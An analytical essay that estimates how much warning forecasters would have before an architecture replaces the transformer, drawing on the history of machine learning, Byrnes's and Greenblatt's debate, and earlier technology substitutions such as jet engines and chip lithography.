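Two papers in 2016 each contained part of the transformer's design. Cheng and colleagues let the words of a single sentence attend to one another, but inside an LSTM, which is a recurrent network. In June, Parikh and colleagues dropped recurrence and beat recurrent models at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their network was shallow and produced only a label, so it did not show that attention alone could generate text. One of the four co-authors, Jakob Uszkoreit, later co-wrote the transformer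 paper, so at least one person thought the idea could be developed further.

In May 2017 a forecaster looking for a rival to recurrent networks would probably have named convolutional networks. ConvS2S, a convolutional translation model by Gehring and colleagues, had outperformed the best recurrent systems. Five weeks later, "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer, which beat the previous best English-to-German results by more than two points on the standard measure. The larger Transformer model had trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Vaswani and colleagues also said they planned to apply the design to images, audio and video.

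From June 2017, the transformer was a visible candidate in translation, but researchers in the rest of language processing kept using LSTMs. In July, Melis and colleagues reported that standard LSTMs, once properly tuned, beat newer language models. In December, Hestness and colleagues published a study of how language models improve with scale. It used LSTMs and didn't cite the transformer paper. ULMFiT and ELMo, two influential systems from early 2018 that learned from large amounts of text before learning a specific task, were also LSTMs.

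In October 2018, BERT used a transformer in place of an LSTM and beat the previous best results on 11 benchmarks. The LSTM's influence at the ACL conference was falling by 2019. A translation specialist therefore had about two years' notice of the decline, and someone who followed language processing more generally may have had less than one.

### Hindsight and the missing failures

The paper by Parikh and colleagues is easy to recognize as a forerunner now because we know which of its features mattered. Small differences often decided which version succeeded. Highway Networks (May 2015) let information skip layers through gates that the network had to learn to open. ResNet, seven months later, removed the gates and added the skipped information back in directly, and networks with more than a hundred layers became much easier to train. A reader of the Highway Networks paper had no obvious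 way to know that the gates were the problem.

Any history that starts from a winner and works backward will find precursors like these. Testing whether they were a useful signal would require a list of everything that looked equally promising in the same year, including ConvS2S and the capsule networks of 2017, and nobody keeps such a list. Its absence is less of a problem for estimating $d$, because $d$ assumes that a replacement is coming, so winners are the right cases to study. It does affect the choice of standard for what counts as a candidate. A standard lenient enough to count Parikh and colleagues' model in 2016 would also have admitted many designs since forgotten, so it would give a longer lead time but a much higher false-alarm rate, $f$.

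Even a fair small-scale test might have understated the transformer's advantage. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and transformers, of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and compared the computing power each needed to reach the same prediction error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as a modern transformer to reach a relatively high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. For the computing budgets of 2017, they estimated a ratio of about 77. Part of the small-scale advantage comes from refinements made after 2017, so the original transformer would have shown a smaller advantage in the smallest tests. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also classes the transformer among the innovations whose benefit depends on computing power.

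These ratios are uncertain, since the larger ones are extrapolated and little research exists on how best to scale up an LSTM. The pattern still matters for detection, because a design could do worse than its rivals in every small test but better in the large ones, a possibility Gundlach and colleagues raise. Suppose a new architecture is half as efficient as the transformer at pilot size, and its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. It would match the transformer at ten times the pilot's computing power and be 16 times as efficient at 100,000 times, but a laboratory that screens designs at pilot size would already have discarded it. The vision transformer followed a similar pattern. It did slightly worse than good convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, and overtook them only with far larger sets of pictures.

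### One leap or many steps?

If successors develop through many small steps, a careful observer has more to notice. Thane Ruthenis's 2025 essay *A Bear Case* predicts that no known way of improving AI will lead to AGI. In the comments under the essay on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, he and several commenters debated whether successors develop this way. Ruthenis argued that evolution can reach a distant design through small changes because every version along the way has to work, while inventors cannot turn a carriage into an airplane by tinkering. His example of a jump was the move to transformers from fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer.

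Thomas Kwa replied that several inventions lay between those two, including skip connections and the LSTM, so only the move from LSTM to transformer could count as a single step. Another commenter thought even that move was more than one step, because attention was already three years old and the 2017 paper combined several ideas, such as running many attention computations side by side. The commenter considered neural translation a much sharper break, because it worked quite differently from the hand-designed systems it soon overtook.

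Kwa's other evidence was the prediction error of the best language models over time. The curve has no jump where transformers appear, only a possible change of slope, which might reflect a change in how the error was measured. He argued that the slope changed by less than a factor of two from that of the best LSTMs up to 2016. For a new architecture to go from nowhere to taking over the world within a year, after eight years of little progress, the slope would have to change by a factor of about eight. He thought it more likely that a new architecture would appear in 2027, overtake transformers in 2029 after two years' warning, and then make AI improve about 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

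Other data also look smooth. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, uses more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The research organization Epoch AI attributes 60% to 95% of the gains in performance to more computing power and training data, which leaves 5% to 40% for new algorithms.

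A steady trend in performance can hide a change of method. A commenter in the 2021 discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* used the game of Go as an example. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players, can be plotted as a continuation of the trend in playing strength. But the older programs, which relied on searching through possible moves, had stalled, and search alone never came near the level of the human champions.

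In language, the switch from LSTMs to transformers may have produced much of the smooth trend. Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) explains how. If the advantage of transformers over LSTMs is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, a laboratory that switched in 2018 and then only built bigger models would appear to have made a further tenfold algorithmic improvement. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they can account for at 2023 budgets, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to transformers. Byrnes guesses that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 come to less than a factor of ten, though he notes that he has never trained a language model.

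So the design came together in steps, but one replacement brought most of the gain. The steps were visible in the literature, but it didn't show which of them would matter, and the performance trend changed, if at all, only once the replacement was under way. Ruthenis gave a plausible explanation for the smooth trend, which is that new approaches start out promising in theory but poor in practice, and people adopt them when they become slightly better than the old ones. If he is right, most successors are publicly visible as unimpressive prototypes for some time before they are adopted.

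### Byrnes's case for almost no warning

Byrnes believes that the prototype stage could end very suddenly. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he assumes, without arguing the point, that language models will never become superintelligent. He defines superintelligence as being much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every domain, and he expects it to come from a system that learns more like the brain does. That would be a new paradigm, which is a bigger change than a new architecture, but his is the most detailed argument available for a successor that nobody sees coming.

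He begins by describing the human cortex as a fairly uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units. The design of the whole brain fits in the genome, and the same design let people invent both farming and computers. He infers that a fairly simple core of intelligence exists and that nobody has found it yet.

Language models become useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to learn nearly everything for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Byrnes therefore expects most of the difficulty to come before the system can do anything that language models can't. He estimates that the research after that point would take 0 to 30 person-years, while the scenario *AI 2027* describes millions of person-years for the same stretch. A team of 15 would finish 30 person-years of work in two years, and a team of 100 in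 under four months. Byrnes estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take zero to two years.

A new approach could go largely unnoticed without being secret. Byrnes thinks the relevant researchers are playing with toy models and publishing the results. Shortly before it takes off, he thinks, the approach will probably be where probabilistic programming is now, with enthusiastic supporters, a few good benchmark scores and little attention from anyone else. An observer with a lenient standard would already have listed it, along with many approaches that will go nowhere, while waiting for an impressive result would leave at most two years' warning.

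The standard objection is that somebody would have found such a powerful method already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. He names exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and notes that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize. Simple ideas can also take a long time to find, and he thinks Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about cause and effect did. His main reply is that the cortex shows that important learning algorithms remain undiscovered.

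Exceptions such as better suitcases are weak evidence, because nobody was spending billions of dollars to find them. The cortex is better evidence that something remains to be found. But Byrnes also says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns, and have failed. The difficulty of the search explains why nobody has succeeded, but it is also a reason to expect a long wait, as one commenter on his essay pointed out. Byrnes himself forecasts 5 to 25 years.

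Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection, that weaker versions would come first. He argues that before anyone has the complete algorithm, people will run inefficient and partial forms of it on large clusters and combine them with language models to get useful results. He expects a system that automates large parts of AI research to appear more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He also points out that the basic recipe for modern language models would fit in a 30-page guide and still took years to develop. Another commenter added that evolution works by small improvements, so each component of the brain's algorithm should have been useful when it appeared. If there are 20 components, researchers might find them one at a time.

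Byrnes answers that language models may already do better at everything a system with missing components can do, so it might impress nobody until it is almost finished. He also doubts that imitation would help the new approach. He contrasts a language model, which learns to repeat a puzzling remark, with a person, who asks what it means.

The history of machine learning supports Greenblatt in that weaker versions came first, as with Cireşan's networks, Parikh's attention model and the diffusion papers of 2015 and 2019. But few people outside the specialty treated them as a warning, as Byrnes would expect. Greenblatt's argument implies a higher detection rate only if the weak versions are useful enough to attract attention, which is more likely now that many companies would pay for a small improvement to a language model. For an ordinary successor to the transformer, which would also learn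 from human text, Greenblatt's account seems the better guide, because Byrnes's reasons for a sudden jump depend on the new system not learning by imitation.

### Laboratories that do not publish

Researchers published all five successors in the table, usually before anyone had built a major product on them. Some of the companies that could find the next one no longer publish such work. When Byrnes asked what algorithmic progress in language models had consisted of since 2019, the reply was that it was "substantially proprietary" and that outsiders have no good account of the improvements after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

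Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Most of these improvements save a little, some halve the computing power needed, and occasionally one cuts it tenfold. A hidden tenfold gain would be about as large as the transformer's advantage in small tests. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, however, Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figures partly count the same progress twice, for instance when engineers regain efficiency they lost by moving to a larger cluster. Amodei also wrote that all current models use the basic transformer architecture, so as of early 2025 he was not hinting at a secret replacement.

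Secrecy shortens the time between a successor becoming public and becoming dominant, but doesn't remove it. By definition, a design is dominant only when most producers have adopted it, and to adopt it they must learn of it from a publication, a leak or a departing employee, or discover it themselves. If the test is instead which single model leads the benchmarks, as in Rush and Frankle's wager, a private design could win without warning.

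Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the next successor comes from a laboratory that keeps it private until release, and that it is then public for one year before it takes over instead of two. If the takeover is equally likely at any time in the next five years, the chance that the successor is visible today falls from 40% to 33%. The reduction is modest because most successors would not be visible yet even with a two-year lead. If the takeover is instead equally likely at any time in the next two years, the chance falls from 100% to 83%.

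### Computing power already in place

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a new design might also spread faster than the transformer did because the data centers already exist. Byrnes adds that the five years from the first large language models to GPT-4 also went into training enough experts in machine learning and large-scale computing, and these experts would already be available for the next approach.

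The effect could be large for a method that improves steadily with computing power. Greenblatt estimates from AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play at Go took roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in the computing budgets of notable models. At that pace, a 30-fold increase takes about two and a half years and a 300-fold increase about four. A company that already owned the chips could make such an increase in one project, and the public would lose most of those years of warning.

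The transformer's takeover is a reason for caution, because it did not depend on new data centers. The first version trained on eight chips, yet most language research still used LSTMs for another year or more. People needed that time to test the design on new tasks and decide it was worth the trouble, and spare chips do little to speed up such decisions.

Developers would also have to learn how to scale a new architecture. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published rules for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text, but the rules put too much of the budget into model size. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected them about two years later, after several companies had trained models on far too little text. Gundlach and colleagues expect that finding the best way to scale another architecture might take a similar effort. An early full-size version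 could therefore perform disappointingly for some time, and during that time it would probably be public or at least rumored. More chips would let laboratories run scaling experiments in parallel, so a lead time of one year is plausible, rather than the two years the record suggests.

### A range for the detection rate

These lead times do not translate directly into $d$, which covers a replacement at any point within the horizon. None of the five successors was recognizable five years before its takeover, but a replacement within five years might come next year, in which case the successor should already be in view. If the takeover is equally likely at any time within a horizon of $h$ years, the chance that it falls within the lead time $L$ is $L/h$, or 1 if the lead time is longer than the horizon. Observers will also fail to recognize some successors, because of secrecy or misleading small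 tests. If they recognize a share $r$, the chance that the successor itself is visible now is

$$v=r\times\min\left(1,\frac{L}{h}\right)$$

The record suggests $L=2$, and $r=0.8$ is a reasonable allowance for successors that people would miss. A pessimistic case, with $L=1$ and $r=0.7$, assumes some of the suddenness Byrnes expects or a private design that competitors copy quickly. An optimistic case, with $L=4$ and $r=0.9$, assumes that companies take years to rebuild their training around a new design, as Rush expects, which would give observers more time. Five cases can't exclude longer leads. Although none of the five past successors was recognizable five years ahead, Laplace's rule gives a one-in-seven chance that the next one will be.

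The value of $d$ also includes cases where observers see some other rival that will fail. If such rivals are equally common whether or not a replacement is coming, then $d=v+(1-v)f$. The last column gives $d$ for $f=0.3$, the illustrative false-alarm rate used earlier. The middle column gives $d$ if the standard is strict enough to rule out false alarms.

| Horizon | $v$: successor itself visible | $d$ if $f=0.3$ |
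|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.35 to 0.90, middle case 0.80 | 0.55 to 0.93, middle case 0.86 |
| 5 years | 0.14 to 0.72, middle case 0.32 | 0.40 to 0.80, middle case 0.52 |
| 10 years | 0.07 to 0.36, middle case 0.16 | 0.35 to 0.55, middle case 0.41 |

The higher figures in the last column don't make absence any stronger as evidence. Substituting $d=v+(1-v)f$ into the likelihood ratio gives

$$\frac{1-d}{1-f}=\frac{(1-v)(1-f)}{1-f}=1-v$$

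so the false-alarm rate cancels. In the middle case, seeing no candidate multiplies the odds of a replacement by 0.20 over two years, by 0.68 over five and by 0.84 over ten.

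## What earlier technology substitutions show

Five successors in machine learning are too few for estimating how long a takeover can last or how often a promising rival fails. Older industries have longer records, which include takeovers that lasted more than a decade and rivals that experts kept expecting to win but never did.

### Breakthroughs and dominant designs

William Abernathy and James Utterback developed the idea of a dominant design in the 1970s to describe how an industry settles on one version of a product. At first, firms sell very different versions, and nobody knows which features customers will want. Early American car buyers could choose between steam, electric and gasoline cars. Once most producers adopt one design, they compete mainly on cost and quality, and they buy machinery that suits only that design. They keep improving it in small steps, and each step makes a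 different design harder to adopt.

In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design*, Anderson and Tushman developed this into a repeating cycle. A breakthrough, which they call a discontinuity, starts a period in which many versions compete. One version becomes the standard, and small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. They tested the cycle on the histories of cement (1888 to 1980), glass (1893 to 1980) and minicomputers (1958 to 1982). Where patents did not interfere, a breakthrough generally led to a single standard, and sales always peaked after the standard emerged. The breakthrough product never became the standard, and the standard was not the best-performing version on the market when it won.

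Each industry had only a handful of such breakthroughs in its recorded history. In an earlier study of cement, airlines and minicomputers, the same pair found that new firms introduced the breakthroughs that made existing skills obsolete, while established firms introduced the ones that built on those skills.

If architectures follow this pattern, the first version of a successor will appear some time before the version that wins, so a forecaster who waits for the winning version will lose some of the available warning. The pattern also suggests that an architecture that learns from the same text on the same chips would probably come from one of today's laboratories, because it would build on their skills. Google, for example, was already a leader in machine translation when it introduced the transformer. But today's laboratories publish less than they did in 2017, so forecasters may find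 it harder to spot an early version.

Murmann and Frenken (2006) reviewed the empirical studies of dominant designs and concluded that researchers had to solve conceptual and empirical problems before they could determine what effects dominant designs have. One problem is whether to look for a dominant design in the whole product or in its parts. A car has a dominant design as a whole, but so do its engine and its brakes, and a change in one may not affect the others. The same ambiguity makes it hard to say whether a hybrid architecture has replaced the transformer.

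### The Fisher–Pry model

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed a formula for how a new technology takes a market from an old one. Let $\tilde f$ be the new technology's share. The share grows in proportion to what the new technology has already won and to what is left to win:

$$\frac{d\tilde f}{dt}=2\alpha\,\tilde f\,(1-\tilde f)$$

The solution is

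$$\frac{\tilde f}{1-\tilde f}=\exp\big(2\alpha(t-t_0)\big)$$

where $t_0$ is the date at which the new technology has half the market and $\alpha$ determines the speed. The left side is the ratio of new to old, and it grows by the same factor every year. Going from 10% of the market to 90% raises that ratio from 1/9 to 9, which is an 81-fold increase and takes $\ln 81/(2\alpha)$, or about $2.2/\alpha$, years.

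A curve of this kind roughly describes how Americans switched from soap to synthetic detergent after the Second World War. Detergent reached half the market around 1951, and its share took about nine years to rise from 10% to 90%. This makes $2\alpha$ about 0.49, so the ratio of detergent to soap grew by 63% a year. The formula gives detergent 8% of the market in 1946, 12% in 1947, 50% in 1951 and 88% in 1955. Someone who knew only the shares for 1946 and 1947 could have worked out the growth factor and predicted the halfway point four years ahead.

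The formula describes a substitution already under way. It has no term for whether one will begin, so it would not have helped anyone in 1935 predict the switch to synthetic detergent. Procter & Gamble had been selling a synthetic detergent, Dreft, since 1933, but it did not clean heavily soiled clothes well. Tide, which did, went on sale in 1946. The formula gives detergent a 0.015% share in 1933 and a positive share in every earlier year, including years before anyone had made a detergent.

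Even after a substitution has begun, early estimates of its speed are poor. Suppose a new technology has 1% of a market. If the ratio of its share to the old technology's doubles every year, it will reach half the market in 6.6 years, but if the ratio grows by 50% a year, it will take 11.3. A few months of noisy sales figures could not distinguish these cases. Fisher and Pry report that their formula fits a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well, but a collection of substitutions leaves out products that reach 3% of a market and then fade.

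A forecaster might instead hope to predict the start of a substitution from performance. On the usual account, a technology's performance follows an S-curve, with slow progress at first, then fast progress, then a plateau as it nears its limits. A substitution happens when the new technology's curve crosses the old one's. If this were right, a forecaster could watch for slowing progress in the incumbent and accelerating progress in a rival.

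Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis have tested this account several times, and the S-curve has done poorly. In 2005 they reported that the performance of 14 technologies in four markets tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) presents a model based on that pattern, called Step And Wait, and compares it with eight others on 25 technologies in six markets. Step And Wait predicted better than the traditional curves. No fixed rate of improvement, such as Moore's law's doubling of the components on a chip about every two years, held across markets.

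In *Demystifying Disruption* (2010), Sood and Tellis examined 36 technologies in seven markets and found that rival technologies often overtook each other more than once. Many coexisted without one displacing the other. Technologies that performed worse than the incumbent when they entered the market rarely displaced the leading firms.

A rival's flat performance is therefore weaker evidence against it than the S-curve implies, because its next jump may be close. But a rival that takes the lead may later lose it.

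### From piston engines to jets

A propeller loses efficiency as its tips approach the speed of sound, so engineers between the wars could calculate roughly how fast propeller aircraft would ever fly. The historian Edward Constant called a foreseeable failure of this kind a "presumptive anomaly". *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) cites Constant's history of the jet engine as a case in which engineers predicted a technology's limits from physics.

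The piston engine, however, still seemed to have room to improve. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) cites Constant's account of the engine's progress from 1910 to 1945. Much of that progress came from companies other than the engine makers. General Electric improved components, and oil companies such as Royal Dutch Shell improved fuels and lubricants.

Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. The Air Ministry showed little interest, and he let the patent lapse in 1935 because he could not afford the renewal fee. His first engine ran on a test bench in 1937. The first jet aircraft, the German Heinkel He 178, flew in August 1939, and Britain and Germany had jet fighters in service by 1944. By about 1950, new fighters normally had jet engines.

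In June 1940, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that included Theodore von Kármán, one of the leading aerodynamicists of the time, judged gas turbines too heavy for aircraft. The jet-powered He 178 had flown ten months earlier, but in secret. The British and American governments announced their jets only in January 1944, so the public had about six years' notice of a change that insiders could have seen 11 years ahead.

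A forecaster in the early 1930s looking for rivals to the gasoline piston engine would probably have picked diesel or steam over the jet engine, which Frank Whittle had patented but not yet built. Packard's diesel aircraft engine had already flown and won the Collier Trophy, a leading American aviation prize, for 1931. In 1933 the Besler brothers flew a steam-powered biplane.

Airlines switched to jets later and with much more warning. The first jet airliner, the Comet, entered service in 1952, and Boeing's 707 followed in 1958. Anyone predicting in 1950 what airlines would fly in 1960 could see jets in every major air force. It was unclear whether jets could be made safe and cheap enough for passengers, and Comet crashes in 1953 and 1954 gave good reason for doubt. So the same successor was almost invisible ten years ahead in one market and obvious in another. By analogy, an architecture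 that already dominates a smaller field, such as DNA or audio analysis, may deserve more attention than its results on language suggest.

Speed records gave little sign of the change either. The last official record by a piston aircraft before the war was 469 miles per hour, in April 1939, and a jet raised it to 606 in November 1945. That increase took six and a half years, and would have taken eight and a half at 16 miles per hour a year, the rate before the mid-1950s. The big jump came in 1956, more than a decade after air forces started buying jets, when the Fairey Delta 2 set a record about 19 years ahead of trend.

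### The long life of optical lithography

Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines, so X-rays and electron beams looked like natural successors to ultraviolet light. According to Henderson, firms began investing in both before 1970. At least one company had electron-beam machines in limited production by 1977, and IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-rays.

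Experts also had a formula that told them when ultraviolet light would fail. The width of the finest line a machine can print is

$$\text{resolution}=k_1\times\frac{\text{wavelength}}{\text{numerical aperture}}$$

where the numerical aperture measures the size of the lens and $k_1$ depends on the lens and the resist. In 1977 experts took $k_1$ to be 1 and the largest usable aperture to be about 0.167. The light then in use had a wavelength of 0.436 microns (thousandths of a millimeter), which gave a finest line of 2.6 microns. The shortest wavelength they thought practical was 0.24 microns, so the technology would end at about 1.4 microns.

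Most of the error came from the assumed aperture. A larger aperture prints finer lines but leaves less room for error in focusing. The depth over which the image stays sharp is $0.5\times\text{wavelength}/\text{aperture}^2$, and chip makers wanted it to be at least three times the resolution. With $k_1=1$, this requires an aperture of no more than 0.5/3, or 0.167. The supposed limit therefore depended partly on what chip makers wanted, not only on physics. Over the 1980s chip makers learned to work with less room for error, lens makers produced apertures above 0.4, and better resists brought $k_1$ down to 0.8 in production. With an aperture of 0.43, the old 0.436-micron light could then print lines of 0.81 microns, well below the supposed limit for any ultraviolet light.

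Experts repeatedly revised their estimates of the limit and were still wrong. When Henderson wrote in 1994, they put it at about 0.2 microns and expected a replacement at the leading edge within three or four years. Adner and Kapoor report that ultraviolet machines reached 0.13 microns in 2001. Researchers had been experimenting since the 1980s with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength short enough to border on X-rays, but chip makers did not begin mass production with it until around 2019.

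A forecaster in 1977 would have seen two well-funded rivals, one of them already in a factory, and an incumbent with a calculable limit. A forecast that the incumbent would soon be replaced would have had unusually strong evidence behind it, and it would have been wrong for at least thirty years. A credible candidate was visible in almost every year, whether or not a replacement was near, so the false-alarm rate $f$ was close to 1. If $f$ is 0.9 and the successor itself has a 32% chance of being visible, seeing a candidate multiplies the odds of replacement by only 1.04.

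The two cases also show that a physical limit is worth trusting when nobody can change the quantities behind it. The speed of sound was fixed, but suppliers and customers could together change every quantity in the lithography formula. Even the wavelength fell in steps from 0.436 to 0.193 microns, below what experts in 1977 had thought practical. The transformer's best-known limit is that attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length. This looks more like the lithography formula, since developers can have attention score fewer pairs of tokens or use it in fewer layers.

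### Why some substitutions take a decade

Adner and Kapoor studied the same industry in more detail, covering all ten new generations of lithography machine that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. Eight of them used optical methods. At launch, each generation could print finer lines than the leading one, an improvement chip makers wanted, but only seven of the ten took over the market.

To explain the differences, they judged whether the mask and resist that chip makers needed for each new machine were ready at launch by counting articles about problems with them in the industry's main journal. They also used published specifications to measure how much the old machines improved after each launch, and interviewed 32 industry experts.

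| Mask and resist for the new machine | Further improvement in the old one | New generations | Time from first sale to overtaking the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Small | Proximity, projection, G-line, 193 nm immersion | 3 years on average |
| Ready | Large | I-line | 7 years |
| Not ready | Small | Electron beam, X-ray | Never happened |
| Not ready | Large | 248 nm, 193 nm, 157 nm | More than 11 years on average; 157 nm never did |

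The 248-nanometer generation shows how the delay arose. The machines went on sale in 1988, but existing resists did not work properly at that wavelength. Conference papers about the problem peaked in 1994, and sales rose as the papers declined. Meanwhile, a new kind of mask improved the resolution of the older I-line machines from 500 nanometers to 350. The new machines therefore had to compete with better I-line machines than the ones they were designed to replace, and took 11 years to overtake them.

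Work on a successor sometimes helped the incumbent. Researchers developed new lens materials for the 157-nanometer generation, and manufacturers used that knowledge to improve the 193-nanometer machines, which then kept the market. When the 193-nanometer generation was late, the industry moved research money into the older 248-nanometer machines to stay on schedule.

The framework fits all ten cases, but this is not a very demanding test, because the framework has only two yes-or-no factors, the cases come from a single industry, and only one case falls in the second row. Adner and Kapoor also acknowledge that they measured how much the old technology later improved, not its potential to improve, and nobody could have known the later improvement at the launch. It is easier to check in advance whether complements, the other products a customer needs to use the new technology, are ready. In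 their example of the hydrogen car, nobody may know when fuel cells will be good enough, but a rapid takeover is very unlikely without a network of hydrogen stations.

How often lithography has changed depends on how broadly a technology is defined. If each generation counts as a new technology, there were seven changes in 37 years, or about one every five years. At that rate, the chance of at least one change in any ten years is 85%. Henderson treats optical lithography as a single technology, so by her definition there were no changes.

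### Jumps in performance

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) collected historical data on 38 trends in 21 areas, from the span of bridges to the strength of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years early it came, so a record that would have taken 50 more years at the previous rate counts as a 50-year jump. It defined a substantial jump as at least ten years and a large one as at least a hundred.

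They found substantial jumps in 20 of the 38 trends and large ones in 15. In 12 trends, or 32%, at least one large jump clearly broke from a well-established trend. Ten events caused these breaks. Nuclear weapons, for example, produced roughly 7,000 years of progress at once in the energy released per unit weight of explosive.

The 32% covers the full length of each trend, which is centuries in some cases, so it is too high as a chance for the next decade. On average, a trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, or about a 1% chance in ten years. Even that is probably too high for technology in general, because the team began with around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt, many of them answers to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). A separate count on the forum LessWrong, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.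 If a third of these survived closer study, as its author guesses, the share would be 8% rather than 32%.

A jump in performance and the replacement of a technology are different events, so neither figure is a base rate for a new architecture. AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won, although it had only two earlier years of results for comparison. It also found no such jump in telecommunications capacity when optical fiber replaced copper. The Eiffel Tower, by contrast, was thousands of years ahead of the trend in height, but builders did not abandon stone and brick for iron towers.

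In a fast-moving field, even an important replacement may be too small to register on this scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency doubles about every eight months. At that rate, the transformer's 77-fold advantage over the LSTM, which Gundlach and colleagues estimated for 2017 budgets, equals a little over four years of progress. A ten-year jump would require about a 33,000-fold improvement. The lack of such jumps in AI is therefore no evidence that its main architecture will stay the same.

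### Do the industrial cases apply to AI?

Changing software avoids the slowest part of many technology substitutions, which is replacing equipment. A chip maker that moves to a new lithography generation buys machines that can cost more than $20 million each, and one production line may need scores of them. An AI laboratory that changes architecture can train the new model in the same data center. Its customers still send and receive text, so most need not know that anything has changed. Laboratories also release new models several times a year, and each release is a chance to switch. Takeover times of 7 or 11 years in lithography are therefore poor estimates for AI, where past takeovers took about two years from the first strong result.

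The comparison is stronger for complements. The transformer is well suited to existing chips, the code that runs models efficiently on them, and the skills of the people who train models. A good design that fits these less well may not show its value, a problem known as the hardware lottery. A design that needs only new code resembles the lithography generations whose masks and resists were ready, while one that needs new chips resembles the 248-nanometer machines. A forecaster can fairly safely rule out the arrival of a design that needs new chips in the next two or three years, even if its results are excellent, without having seen every candidate.

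The transformer also has plenty of room to improve, and a great deal of money is going into that work. Some of the improvement comes from its rivals, much as the 193-nanometer machines benefited from research on their intended successor. Researchers developed linear attention as an alternative to full attention, and developers such as Alibaba now combine the two in hybrids. Such borrowing shifts the odds from a clean replacement toward a gradual one. The closest match in lithography is the I-line generation, which coexisted with its predecessor for seven years. Its complements were ready while the old machines kept improving.

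Since the 1990s the chip industry has published joint roadmaps of which generation of lithography it expected to use and when, and companies shifted their research budgets as the roadmaps changed. No comparable document exists for AI architectures, so outsiders have to infer plans from published papers and released models.

### What completed substitutions leave out

Most histories of substitution start from technologies that won. This raises the apparent base rate, because it leaves out industries whose main technology never changed. Suppose every industry has a 1% chance a year of replacing its main technology, and a historian has 50 years of records. About 39% of industries will have had at least one replacement. If the historian studies only those industries, they will average 1.27 replacements each, which implies a rate of 2.5% a year instead of the true 1%.

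Failed rivals disappear from the record too. Adner and Kapoor's study is more complete than most because it includes the three generations that reached the market and lost. But it leaves out two others from the 1970s, ion-beam and electron-projection lithography, which never got beyond research. Adding them lowers the success rate from seven in ten to seven in twelve, and counting every idea that a laboratory tried would lower it much further. A forecaster who learns only about the winners will overestimate the next promising candidate's chance of success.

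A list of finished substitutions tends to make lead times look too short, because slow substitutions take longer to finish and are more likely to be missing from it. A historian of lithography in 1995 would have counted the I-line's seven-year takeover but missed the 248-nanometer generation, which was then seven years into an 11-year takeover.

The record of machine learning since 2012 may have the same bias. Suppose successors became visible at a steady rate over those 14 years, and that half of them need two years to take over and half need ten. A two-year takeover is complete by now if it began in the first 12 years, but a ten-year takeover is complete only if it began in the first four. Slow cases would then make up a quarter of completed takeovers, although they are half of all successors. The chance that five completed cases would all be fast is $0.75^5$, or 24%. So the five short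 lead times in machine learning don't rule out that half of all successors are visible for ten years before they take over.

In such a world, not seeing a candidate would be stronger evidence against replacement than the five cases suggest. If the horizon is five years and observers recognize 80% of successors, the chance that a coming successor is already visible would be $0.8\times(0.5\times0.4+0.5\times1)$, or 56%, compared with 32% if every lead time is two years. Not seeing a candidate would then multiply the odds of replacement by 0.44 instead of 0.68.

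## Which candidates are visible at the end of 2026

The argument from absence starts from the claim that nobody can see a convincing rival to the transformer. At the end of 2026, this is true by some standards and plainly false by others. Four standards cover most of what people mean by the claim.

1. **Publication:** somebody has published the idea.
2. **Small-scale parity:** the design has matched transformers in models of up to about ten billion parameters, with the same training computation.
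3. **Outside confirmation:** people other than its developers have confirmed an advantage in large models.
4. **Leading use:** companies use it in leading models.

The transformer was published in June 2017, in a paper that showed it matching existing models at small scale. OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT provided outside confirmation in 2018, and the transformer was dominant by about 2019.

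### Recurrent networks without attention

Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM replace attention with a fixed-size state carried from token to token. All three have been public since 2023 or 2024. Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. Such comparisons are easier to interpret when the models have the same training text and computing budget.

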